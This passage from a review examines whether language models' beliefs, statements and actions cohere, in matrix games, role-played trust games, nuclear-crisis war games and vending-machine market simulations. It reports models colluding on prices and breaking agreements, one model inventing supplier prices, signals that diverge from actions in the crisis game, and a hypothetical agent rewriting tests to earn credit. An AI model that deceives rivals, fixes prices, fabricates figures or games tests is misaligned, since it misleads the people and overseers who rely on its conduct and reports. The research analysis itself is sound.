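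Part of the decline may be an artefact of the logarithmic scale. After ten Lefts in a row, the odds that the buyer is soft are 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.90%. An eleventh should double the odds, but that raises the probability only to 99.95%. A model or probe that can't distinguish the two probabilities will look as if it has stopped learning, although the difference has almost no effect on the best move. Under-reaction matters more when the evidence is mixed and the belief is still near a threshold, as it is for the seller after three moves.

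The network's record of past moves was also uneven. In round 15, probes learned to recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama fastest and those from the middle rounds slowest. The researchers warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end of a relationship and cheating in between. They did not test such an opponent, and a move that is harder for probes to recover may still influence the model's choices.

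### Points left on the table

The main evidence for a belief-action gap is that Llama 3.1 70B would usually have earned more by acting on its own internal belief. Researchers compared the average payoff from the model's play with that from a best response to its internal belief in each of 1,000 two-action games, and the best response earned more in about 95% of them. The model's play covered 34.4% of the distance between the payoffs of random and perfect play, about as much as a player who picks the better action two times in three. Best-responding to its internal belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining distance, for a total of about 97.5%.

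The 95% figure sounds worse than it is, because it includes games in which the model preferred the right action but gave the wrong one some probability. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only each model's most probable action, and it also appeared with stated beliefs. More importantly, the belief in this test is the opponent's rate of playing each action, the one quantity that a simple formula could estimate almost as well from the raw record. The result therefore shows that the models failed to use information easily available in their prompts, but it is weaker evidence that they formed a belief and then ignored it.

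Part of the gap comes from the letters used to label the options. When the best response was labelled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%. When it was labelled B, the probability was much lower and varied widely, even if the model's internal belief clearly favoured B. Llama still preferred A when B came first in the list.

The researchers also tried to change the internal beliefs directly, a method called steering. They added the probe's weights to the network's activity to push it towards a chosen belief, such as that an opponent holds a high card. They then checked whether the model's moves came closer to those it makes when the belief is true. In the two-action games this worked in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, and in The Chameleon, the results were about chance. The beliefs therefore have a weak effect on the moves. Alternatively,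 the network may spread a belief over many directions, of which the probe found only one.

A simpler remedy, writing the internal belief into the prompt, changed the models' moves considerably and reduced the preference for A, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs. Evidently, a correct forecast is not enough if the model doesn't also use it to calculate expected payoffs.

### Models that reason before they move

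The researchers repeated the tests that don't need access to a model's internals on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, and on GPT-5.4 mini, which did not. In almost all cases the reasoning models stated much more accurate beliefs. They identified the opponent better when its habits differed between red and blue rounds than when they didn't, probably because they could use the extra evidence instead of being confused by it. Reasoning also mostly removed the letter bias, whereas GPT-5.4 mini still favoured B. Bayesian coherence declined over the rounds in all three models, though more slowly in the two that reasoned.

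Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini had almost no belief-action gap in two-action games. Best-responding to its stated beliefs would have earned more in only 8.5% of games. With three actions, the figure rose to 28.1%. Three-action games are still simple compared with most simulations, including the nuclear crisis games in which testers compare models' forecasts with their moves. The researchers report this payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini, so how often the reasoning models act against their own forecasts is unknown.

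Claude Sonnet 4.6 included its beliefs about the opponent's strategy in its written reasoning. This may explain much of the improvement, because a written forecast can influence the next token like any other part of the prompt. It also makes it easier to check whether the model's actions match its stated beliefs, provided that the written forecast is the one the model uses.

### GPT-4o's opinion of other players

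Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, compared GPT-4o's moves with its forecasts of other players' moves. One of their games was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. GPT-4o stated what it would do in each position and how likely other participants were to cooperate there. It had to answer in at most 20 characters, which left no room for reasoning. The researchers also tested two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o3-mini and o4-mini, and took figures for 112 people from an earlier study. These are averages over six versions of the game with different payoffs:

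| | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Expects others to do so | 33% | 53% | 11% | 18% |
| Cooperates after the other player cooperates | 31% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Expects others to do so | 28% | 67% | 6% | 14% |
| Cooperates after the other player defects | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Expects others to do so | 11% | 33% | 5% | 12% |

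People expected others to behave roughly as they did, while GPT-4o cooperated far more than it predicted others would. Lu and colleagues call this an inconsistency between belief and action, but it need not be one, since a generous person can believe that others are less generous. A better test is whether GPT-4o's moves are best responses to its predictions, which can be roughly checked from the published averages.

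In one version, two cooperators get 45 points each and two defectors get 15 each, while a lone defector gets 90 and leaves the cooperator with 10. GPT-4o expected 63% of players to answer cooperation with cooperation and 32% to answer defection with it. Its expected payoff was 0.63 × 45 + 0.37 × 10, or about 32 points, for cooperating first and 0.32 × 90 + 0.68 × 15 = 39 for defecting. GPT-4o cooperated in 94% of runs, giving up about 7 expected points each time. By the same calculation, cooperating is better in three of the other five versions, and defecting is better by only about a point in the other two. Lu and colleagues also used a trust game, in which the first player can invest and the second can share the proceeds or keep them. Based on GPT-4o's forecasts, investing was the better choice in all six versions, and it invested 97% of the time. As a first mover, it mostly acted in line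 with its beliefs.

GPT-4o's moves as second player are harder to justify by the points it earns. Once the first player has cooperated, the second doesn't have to predict anything, because defecting always earns more points. GPT-4o cooperated anyway, even when this meant taking 45 points instead of 90. A dislike of inequality could explain that. Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function in which GPT-4o loses 0.61 points of value for every point it is ahead. Taking 90 while the other player gets 10 is then worth 90 − 0.61 × 80, or about 41, which is less than 45. However, they estimated the 0.61 from the same choices, so the match doesn't independently confirm the explanation. GPT-4o also cooperated at nearly the same rate whatever the payoffs, while people's rate as first movers ranged from 18% to 43%. It may be following a rule such as "cooperate when possible" without weighing the payoffs.

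The reasoning models behaved like payoff maximisers. They almost never cooperated or invested, predicted little cooperation from others, and accepted every unequal offer in a bargaining game where refusing would have left them with less. Their moves fit their beliefs well, but they predicted the human participants' behaviour poorly. In one version, half of the people cooperated if the first player had cooperated, and only 4% did if the first player had defected. Against them, a first player would have earned about 47 points on average by cooperating and about 32 by defecting, yet o3-mini never cooperated first in that version. The prompt didn't identify the other participants, so o3-mini may have been predicting the moves of players like itself.

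Lu and colleagues then tried to train GPT-4o to maximise its own payoff, using 400 worked examples of how to calculate the best response to a given forecast in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trained model never cooperated as a second player, which is correct for a payoff maximiser. As a first player it always cooperated, although defecting would have earned more points given its own forecasts. In the version with the 45-point reward, it gave up about 23 points each time. Lu and colleagues suspect this happened because cooperating first was the right answer in many of their examples. If so, the model learned a common answer instead of the calculation that produced it. The original GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates when it was told that it was self-interested.

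### Simulated people in a trust game

In social research, the relevant beliefs are those a model reports about the people it portrays. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' portrayals of people match their stated beliefs about how such people behave. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B played 50 characters, each with an age, education, political views, personality traits and other attributes. Every character received $10 and decided how much to send to a second player. The game tripled this amount, and the second player could return any part of it.

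The researchers also asked the models to rank groups, such as age groups, by how trusting they are. They compared this ranking with the average amounts that the simulated groups sent, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. The median correlation across nine attributes was 0.80 for Gemma and the smaller Llama, and 0.49 for the larger Llama. When the researchers explained the game before asking, the median fell to 0.40 for Gemma and the smaller Llama and was almost unchanged, at 0.50, for the larger Llama.

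These figures are rough because dividing fifty characters into groups leaves few in each, and an attribute with only two groups can score only 1 or −1. On citizenship, the smaller Llama's score went from 1 to −1 when the question asked about dollars instead of trust.

The dollar question revealed a more systematic problem. The models estimated the average amount that each group would send and how much it would vary, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate the share of all variation that an attribute explains. This share was generally higher than in the actual play, so the models described people in general as differing more by attribute than their own characters did. For openness to experience, a personality trait, the two shares differed by about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 in all three models.

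The researchers then added beliefs to the role-play prompt. They used either the model's own ranking or an altered one, and measured how well the amounts sent matched it:

| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

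Reminding the Llama models of their own beliefs made their play more consistent with those beliefs, but the same reminder made Gemma's play less consistent. Giving the models different beliefs mostly failed to change how they played. This is a problem for a social scientist who wants to simulate a society in which, say, the old are more generous than the young, because the model may accept that premise and still portray people as it did before.

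Mannekote and colleagues also asked the models to predict what a single character would do over six rounds with a partner who always returned $1, $3 or $5 if enough money was available. The predictions generally got worse in later rounds. Small errors may build up from round to round, so some decline would be normal even for a fairly consistent player.

### Survey answers and conversations

Conversations are a harder test because no payoff table defines the right move. Mooney and colleagues compared agents' survey answers with their later conversations, a method they call Latent Profiling. They used theories of human behaviour to set the expected patterns and tested nine open models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. Each agent rated a statement, such as "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi", from 1 to 5 and answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily other people sway it. Another model,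 Qwen3-32B, then rated how much each pair of agents agreed in conversation, also from 1 to 5. The scores below are for Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the nine.

| Expected pattern | Result for Gemma 3 12B | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement falls as opinions diverge | 3.76 with the same opinion, 1.90 with opposite ones | 5 of 9 |
| Pairs that are easier to sway agree more | They did | 7 of 9 |
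| Telling agents to take a firm stance unites like-minded pairs and divides opposed ones | Agreement rose by 0.48 in like-minded pairs and by 0.20 in opposed ones | 1 of 9 |
| A shared dislike unites as much as a shared liking | 2.6 for dislike, 4.8 for liking | 0 of 9 |
| The topic makes no difference when opinions are the same | Differences of up to 0.71 | 0 of 9 |
| Among opposed pairs, those hardest to sway agree least | They agreed most | 1 of 9 |

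Mooney and colleagues classify the first two patterns as surface-level and the other four as in-depth. The design is good because it can reveal inconsistencies that don't show up in a single transcript. But the measurements behind several of the failures are questionable.

The judge seems to have confused agreement with a statement and agreement between the characters. In one of the paper's examples, two characters both reject the idea that spring is better than autumn. One calls autumn the best season, the other complains that spring is muddy, and the judge gives them 2 out of 5. Two opponents of immigration get a 1, though neither contradicts the other. Yet two mountain lovers who both reject the statement that beaches are better get a 5. Errors like these would make characters who share a dislike appear to disagree, and would also create differences between topics. All nine models failed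 the tests for both effects, and the same judge scored them all.

The openness score has a flaw as well. It counts every "yes" as openness, but two of the nine questions ask whether the agent is comfortable disagreeing and whether it stands firm under opposition. A stubborn agent that answers accurately therefore scores 2, while one that says no to everything scores 0. This makes the test of which pairs are hardest to sway less reliable. The firm-stance result depends less on these problems and is better evidence that the agents drift towards agreement whatever their profiles.

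### Model size and written reasoning

Larger models did better on the simpler patterns. In Mooney and colleagues' study, all three models with at least 8 billion parameters passed both surface tests, and the three smallest failed the one on diverging opinions. Gemma 3 12B passed none of the in-depth tests, but given the problems with the judge, that is weak evidence about how a much larger model would do.

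*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* also compares Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The largest had the most accurate beliefs on average, while the ranking of the two smaller ones varied by task. In versions without instruction training, internal beliefs were also mostly more accurate than stated ones, so instruction training is probably not the main cause of that difference.

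Written reasoning seems to matter more than size within this range. The weak link between forecasts and moves in the mid-sized open models therefore poorly predicts what GPT-5 does in a two-action game, and the newest models may do even better. Slower learning over many rounds is more likely to persist in newer models, since it appeared in every model tested, including those that reasoned.

The question is more open for simulated people because neither study of them included a reasoning model. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that reasoning could help a model apply its stated beliefs. Reasoning could also make the model abandon its role. A generous character should send money even when it expects little back, but a model that calculates the best payoff, as o3-mini and o4-mini appear to do, might keep the $10 whichever character it is playing. A tester could check this by having one model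 play the same characters with reasoning on and off, then comparing both sets of moves with what the model says those characters would do.

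## How models behave against other models in games, crises and markets

In many of the tests so far, the other player was a simple program or a hypothetical stranger who made no actual moves. When both players are language models, each responds to the other's moves, so an erratic model can make a steady one look erratic too. A model is coherent here if it responds the same way whenever others treat it the same way, and if its actions match what it says to them.

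### Repeated games

Elif Akata and colleagues carried out one of the first systematic studies, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 and other early models play small games for ten rounds, against each other and against simple programs. GPT-4 did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but if a partner defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game, GPT-4 kept defecting.

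GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite against a program that alternated, even though it could predict the program's next move when asked. Its play improved when the researchers had it write down a prediction before each move, so that the forecast was in its prompt when it chose.

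In *Strategic intelligence in large language models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) looked for stable styles of play. They entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments alongside classic programs such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. They described each player by how often it cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat, for example, always cooperates after the two outcomes in which the opponent cooperated, and never after the other two.

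Across nearly 32,000 decisions, the models had distinct "strategic fingerprints". According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when this was ruinous, and Anthropic's Claude was flexible.

A model with a stable fingerprint can still play badly, because the best move depends on how long the game is likely to last. In the arms agreement, both states get 3 points a round if they keep it and 1 if they both break it, and a state that breaks it alone gets 5. Suppose the rival keeps the agreement until the first betrayal and then breaks it for good. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, keeping the agreement earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average and breaking it earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so keeping it is better when δ is above one half. A player trying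 to maximize its own points should therefore cooperate if the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, and defect if the chance is 75%. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied this chance for that reason. A model that cooperates whatever the chance has a clear fingerprint, but its choices either don't account for the game's likely length or serve some goal besides its own points.

### When play settles down

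Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks whether reasoning agents that play each other repeatedly eventually reach a Nash equilibrium. Economists proved in the 1990s that players reach one if they learn by Bayes' rule, always choose a best response, and start with beliefs that give the truth at least some weight. Language models sample their actions, so they don't meet the condition of always choosing a best response.

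Kang replaces it with a weaker one, called posterior sampling. The agent picks one guess about its opponent at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each guess is, and plays the best response to that guess. Suppose a model is 70% sure that its rival will punish betrayal and 30% sure that the rival always breaks agreements. It will keep the agreement in about 70% of draws and break it in the other 30%, which looks incoherent to a tester who repeats the question. If evidence raises the 70% to 99%, the model will break the agreement in only about 1% of draws. Kang proves that posterior sampling is enough for play to approach an equilibrium in a large class of games, even when the agents have to learn their own payoffs from noisy results. Some inconsistency early in a game may therefore come from uncertainty about the opponent, and a tester can check whether it shrinks as the model gets more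 evidence.

An agent that looks only one round ahead does worse, because it settles into an equilibrium of the single round. In the arms agreement, this means that both sides break the agreement and earn 1 point each. Agents that compare whole plans can sustain cooperation at 3 points each, because they take into account the points they would lose later by betraying the other side. Kang ran Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open reasoning model, against copies of itself in five repeated games and reports that the results match these predictions.

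The theorem is narrower than the title suggests. It describes what happens eventually but gives no number of rounds, and it excludes games like rock-paper-scissors, which have no equilibrium in fixed moves. The successful agent in the experiments was Qwen inside a procedure that told it to sample a guess and evaluate plans against it, so its success was partly due to the procedure. The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that models keep learning in a Bayesian way. In the two-action games described earlier, models' beliefs tracked the evidence much less well by the tenth round. If learning fades before a model has identified its opponent, the proof no longer applies.

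Letting models talk before a game may make their play steadier. In their 2026 study of small models, Lore and Heydari let players exchange a short message before a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The message did not affect payoffs or commit either player to a move. Cooperation still followed a less noisy course in most combinations of model and story, and the most erratic models steadied the most, but in a few combinations play became less stable. The message may help because it puts a plan into both players' prompts, which their later moves can follow. Steadier play is not necessarily more honest, though, and a player can also use a message to mislead.

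### Payne's nuclear crisis

Earlier war games with language models gave worrying results but allowed little time for reputations to form. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight simulated nations and found that several tended to escalate. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive in some respects, reacted strongly to details of the scenario, and hardly changed their play when the characters' traits changed. (Rewording alone can also alter models' military advice.)

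Payne designed a longer contest in which leaders announce one thing and may do another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides went through the same steps without seeing the other's current choice:

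| Step | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Reflection | How credible the rival has been, how well each side judges the other, and how the crisis stands |
| Forecast | The rival's next action, with a level of confidence |
| Signal | The action it announces, and any conditional threat |
| Action | What it actually does, with a private explanation |

The models chose from 30 options, described only in words. Payne gave each option a hidden number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A full conventional assault was 80, the first tactical nuclear strike 450 and a nuclear threat against cities 850. The side with the higher number on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Each side could see its rival's last five signals and actions, and serious betrayals stayed visible for longer.

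### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. These are the wins and losses without the games that models played against themselves:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. Twelve games is a small sample, but if the deadline had made no difference, all six wins would have fallen in the deadline games by chance about 3% of the time. The change in GPT-5.2's behavior is stronger evidence of the deadline's effect than the change in its results. With a deadline, its average action rose from 78 to 200 on Payne's scale, while Claude's and Gemini's barely changed. It used tactical nuclear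 weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A change of opponents doesn't explain the reversal, since GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games against Claude and won all three with a deadline.

However, the deadlines came with different stories, and Payne accepts that the effects of deadline and story can't be fully separated. One deadline prompt includes a warning that the side that hesitates faces total annihilation, and another includes the words "all options must be considered". The scenario that best isolates the deadline's effect is a contest over mineral deposits, whose prompt includes a winner-takes-all deadline but no encouragement to strike first. GPT-5.2 won both of its games there, with peak actions between 450 and 725. On the last turn of one, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover".

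One set of preferences could produce both kinds of behaviour. Suppose GPT-5.2 assigns a utility of −100 to defeat and −60 to using a nuclear weapon. If it estimates that restraint carries a 40% risk of defeat, restraint has an expected utility of −40, so it holds back. On the last turn of a game it is losing, restraint means certain defeat, at −100, so a strike that is very likely to work is better.

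This account holds only if GPT-5.2 was too optimistic when it had time left, and it was. On average, it forecast rivals 43 points below their actual level, while Claude's forecasts were only 6 points too high. GPT-5.2 was less coherent in staying optimistic while it was losing. In one open-ended game, it even wrote that it was aware of the situation but wasn't correcting its course. Payne suspects that training on human feedback taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation unless the alternative is certain defeat, but notes that an outsider can't prove this.

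### Deception or noise?

Payne counts a signal as matched if the action was within 50 points of it:

| | Matched | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

A model that announces one thing and does another may be deceiving its rival or simply being inconsistent. If the gaps between its announcements and actions are strategic, they should tend to help the model and recur in similar situations, whereas noise should be unpredictable and fall on both sides of what it announced.

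By that standard Gemini looks noisy. Payne writes that it exceeded its signals at all levels, but it did less than it signalled slightly more often than it did more. Gemini called its unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait", but its record would look the same whether it randomised on purpose or couldn't keep to a plan. GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it announced. It also issued 241 conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34, and often failed to follow through, which made its warnings easy to dismiss.

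Claude showed the opposite tendency. Its actions below 200 matched its signals 84% of the time. Actions between 200 and 500 went further than it had announced in 70% of cases, and those above 500 did so in 60%. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust when the stakes were low and exploiting it when they were high.

Sorting the turns by action produces part of this pattern. A player that picked its signal and action independently at random, each equally likely to be 100, 300 or 700, would appear to overshoot its signal in 67% of the turns when its action was 700, and never to fall short. This is close to Claude's record for actions above 500. Sorting by signal would avoid this problem and show how Claude tends to act after a given signal, which a rival can learn and use.

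If Payne used the 50-point margin here too, it also makes signals easier to match at low stakes. The conventional options are mostly 10 points apart, so a leader who announces comprehensive sanctions (30) and launches a ground advance (70) still counts as having kept to the signal. Most of the nuclear options are 75 to 150 points apart, so a single step from the signal counts as a breach. Claude's 84% match rate at low stakes is higher than the random player's would be, but the difference between low and high stakes is probably smaller than it looks.

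It is also unclear whether the false signals could have fooled a rival. Payne describes them in one place as messages that a rival must decide whether to trust before acting, but says elsewhere that the rival sees a signal only on the next turn, together with the action taken. If the second description is right, a false signal can shape a reputation but can't mislead anyone about the current turn. Claude's biggest reported gap, from a signal of 175 to an action of 850, came on turn 40, the last turn, when reputation could no longer matter. Payne quotes Claude's explanation of that move as an acknowledgement of the strategy, but Claude doesn't mention its own signal in the passage. It explains why it is going beyond the action it predicted from its rival, an explanation the instructions required.

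GPT-5.2's most dramatic attack matched what it had announced. On turn 18 of one game, it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19, it announced an expanded nuclear campaign (725) and ordered exactly that. Gemini had concluded that the warnings were a bluff. The earlier bluffs made the attack a surprise, but nothing in the sequence shows that GPT-5.2 planned the surprise.

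To tell whether a model that signals one action and takes another is deceptive or confused, a tester could replay the same turn many times and see whether the mismatch keeps the same direction. The tester could also have the model privately record its intended action before it writes the signal, since it may not otherwise have chosen one by then. The most informative change would be to tell the model that its rival will never see the signal. A deceptive model would then have no reason to misstate its plan, so a continuing mismatch would suggest confusion.

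### Accidents and missing concessions

The simulation created some of the gaps between what models announced and what they did. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher, and only the affected side learned that this was an accident. This happened 46 times in about 650 decisions. In the turn-by-turn record of GPT-5.2's attack, Payne lists the action as 1,000, the level after the accident. If the match rates also use these altered actions, accidents could account for up to two in five of the cases in which a model went further than it announced.

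Accidents also caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear strikes. It had ordered level 725 in one game and level 950, a final warning, in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, which it did once, by turn 4 of the scenario in which hesitation supposedly meant annihilation. Claude never went that far, although it threatened cities in 64% of its games. Its peak level was about the same with and without a deadline, so this limit was one of the steadier features of the tournament.

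No model ever made a concession. Models never used the eight options below zero, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have made capitulation harder to learn than escalation.

A simpler explanation lies in the rules. Territory goes to whichever side acts more aggressively, territory decides the winner, and no outcome rewards a compromise. Players are also told repeatedly that backing down will bring defections, decline or destruction. A player who believes the prompt and wants to win has almost no reason to concede. The result fits a consistent pursuit of victory, but a version where both sides could gain from a settlement would be a more revealing test.

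A related criticism, which Payne calls legitimate, is that the Cold War setting may have primed the models to act out a familiar story. Payne replies that each model played both countries and kept its style, and that the same briefing led to very different conduct. GPT-5.2 against itself spent 40 turns without going beyond talk of nuclear weapons, while Claude against itself reached a nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. These are good reasons to think the briefing did not dictate the outcome, but it could still have pushed every model towards escalation. A shared push would leave the differences between the models intact, and there are no games without the briefing to compare against.

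The briefing clearly affected how the models described themselves. It describes the leader of State Beta as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. Payne quotes several passages about the value of seeming unpredictable as typical of Gemini, but a footnote attributes one of them to Claude, which was playing the same leader against a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 never reasoned this way, so the model matters as well as the role. Each model also had to rate its own forecasting and self-knowledge every turn, so its remarks about its own biases are partly responses to that instruction.

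### A price floor of $2.15

Broken promises are easier to interpret in a market, where their effects can be measured in money. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a single-player simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to end with as much money as possible. In the multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, rival models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

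Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, reports that Opus's water sales then fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it, calling the move competitive and not fraudulent. When Opus matched the $2.14, Sol complained to the management and asked it to punish Opus for breaking the agreement.

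Whether Sol's undercut made sense depends on how it expected the others to respond. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and split evenly when prices are equal. With everyone at $2.15, each seller earns 10 × $0.65 = $6.50 a day. A seller alone at $2.14 earns 30 × $0.64 = $19.20. If the others match the new price the next day, everyone earns $6.40 a day from then on, and the undercutter earns more in total than by staying at $2.15 unless more than 128 days remain. If they retaliate by selling at cost, later profits fall to zero, and undercutting earns more only in the last two days. Opus only matched the price, so a forecast of mild retaliation would have justified Sol's move.

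Sol's complaint contradicted its conduct, since it appealed to an agreement that Sol had broken first. But complaining was consistent with the goal of beating Opus, and an email takes little effort. Sol's actions followed its instructions rather well, even though its statements were incoherent.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi. These counts are not rates of dishonesty, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 over six Arena games, while Sol refunded $655 and still won. Opus 5 also recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, and later proposed price floors anyway. This shows a gap between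 belief and action only if Opus 5 wanted to obey the law in the simulation, and it may have known the rule but given it little weight.

Price-fixing can be coherent. Kang cites earlier research in which pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages, and high prices can be an equilibrium when sellers expect to meet again. A more useful test of coherence is whether a model treats offers to collude the same way each time, and some models have been quite consistent within a single version. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part.

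The tendency to collude has risen and fallen between model versions. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, released soon afterwards, was the only model to start price-fixing when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. This doesn't look like a steady effect of scale. Changes in training probably matter more, but the rival models also differed between tests. Opus 5.5 didn't collude, but neither did its rivals, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, so nobody has shown how it would respond to the rivals that Opus 5 faced.

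Andon Labs also uses a stricter test for lies than the nuclear study does. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 gave a new supplier a list of prices it claimed to have paid before, and every one was 78% to 80% of the real price. Memory errors would have made some prices too high and others too low.

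### When a teammate cheats

Other agents can also change a model's behavior without bargaining with it. An agent on a team might engage in reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task without doing it properly, for example by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. If a teammate that works honestly when alone sees this succeed and starts cheating too, its behavior looks inconsistent.

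Such a change could be a sensible response to new information. Suppose honest work earns credit 60% of the time, and an agent that cares only about credit thinks a cheat has a 20% chance of being accepted. It should work honestly. If it then sees a cheat accepted and raises its estimate to 90%, it should start cheating. Its belief about what the supervisor will reward has changed, but its values haven't. On this account, the agent was honest when alone but never firmly committed to honesty, so a test of single agents would have overestimated its commitment.

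By the same reasoning, a *rejected* cheat should discourage imitation, because it lowers the estimated chance of acceptance. A tester could show some agents an accepted cheat and others a rejected one. If both groups then cheated about equally often, and more often than agents working alone, they would probably be copying a teammate and paying too little attention to the outcome. That behaviour would be predictable, but it would fit neither the pursuit of credit nor a commitment to honest work. The simulated survey respondents who drifted towards agreement regardless of their profiles may have had a similar weakness.

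Counting cheats in a large network of agents would be weaker evidence. Cheaters may have cheating neighbours partly because they influenced those neighbours, so the tester has to control which agents see an example of cheating first.

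## Whether agents keep one goal over long runs

An agent is coherent over time if its late actions still serve the goal it started with, and goal drift is a departure from that goal. An agent that copies a cheating teammate may also copy its own earlier behavior. After a few hundred steps, most of its context is a record of its own actions, and the instruction that set its goal is a few lines at the top.

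### Small errors and repairs

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single mistake ruins the run. As with repeated attempts at one question, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ:

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

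A simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. To complete 3,000 steps without a mistake in nine runs out of ten, an agent could make only one mistake in about 28,500 steps on average.

An agent running a simulated shop can recover from most mistakes. If it orders too much lemonade, it can sell the extra slowly, and if it forgets a price, it can look it up. Suppose that at each step an agent goes off course with probability e if it is on course, and recovers with probability r if it is off course. Over a long run, it spends a share e / (e + r) of its time off course. If e is 1% and r is 20%, that share is just under 5%, however long the run lasts. If r is only 0.1%, the share is 91%, even though the agent is just as likely to slip at each step when it is on course.

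Recovery may also get harder the longer a mistake lasts. If the same action appears forty times in a document, it will probably appear again, and the model continues the document accordingly. This tendency helps an agent stay on course when it has acted well so far, but it can also make the agent repeat a mistake.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a stock-trading simulation. The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm and starts with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invests in. The stocks fall into two groups, one for each goal, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is serving. The agent receives emails from unhappy stakeholders and news about successful rivals that push it towards the other goal, but none of these messages contains an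 instruction to switch.

The researchers calculated the share of the available budget that went into stocks matching the assigned goal. They did this for a baseline run without pressure (φ_b) and for the test run (φ_e). The drift score is

GD = φ_b − φ_e

or 0 if the test run's share is higher. An agent that invests 80% of its budget in the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

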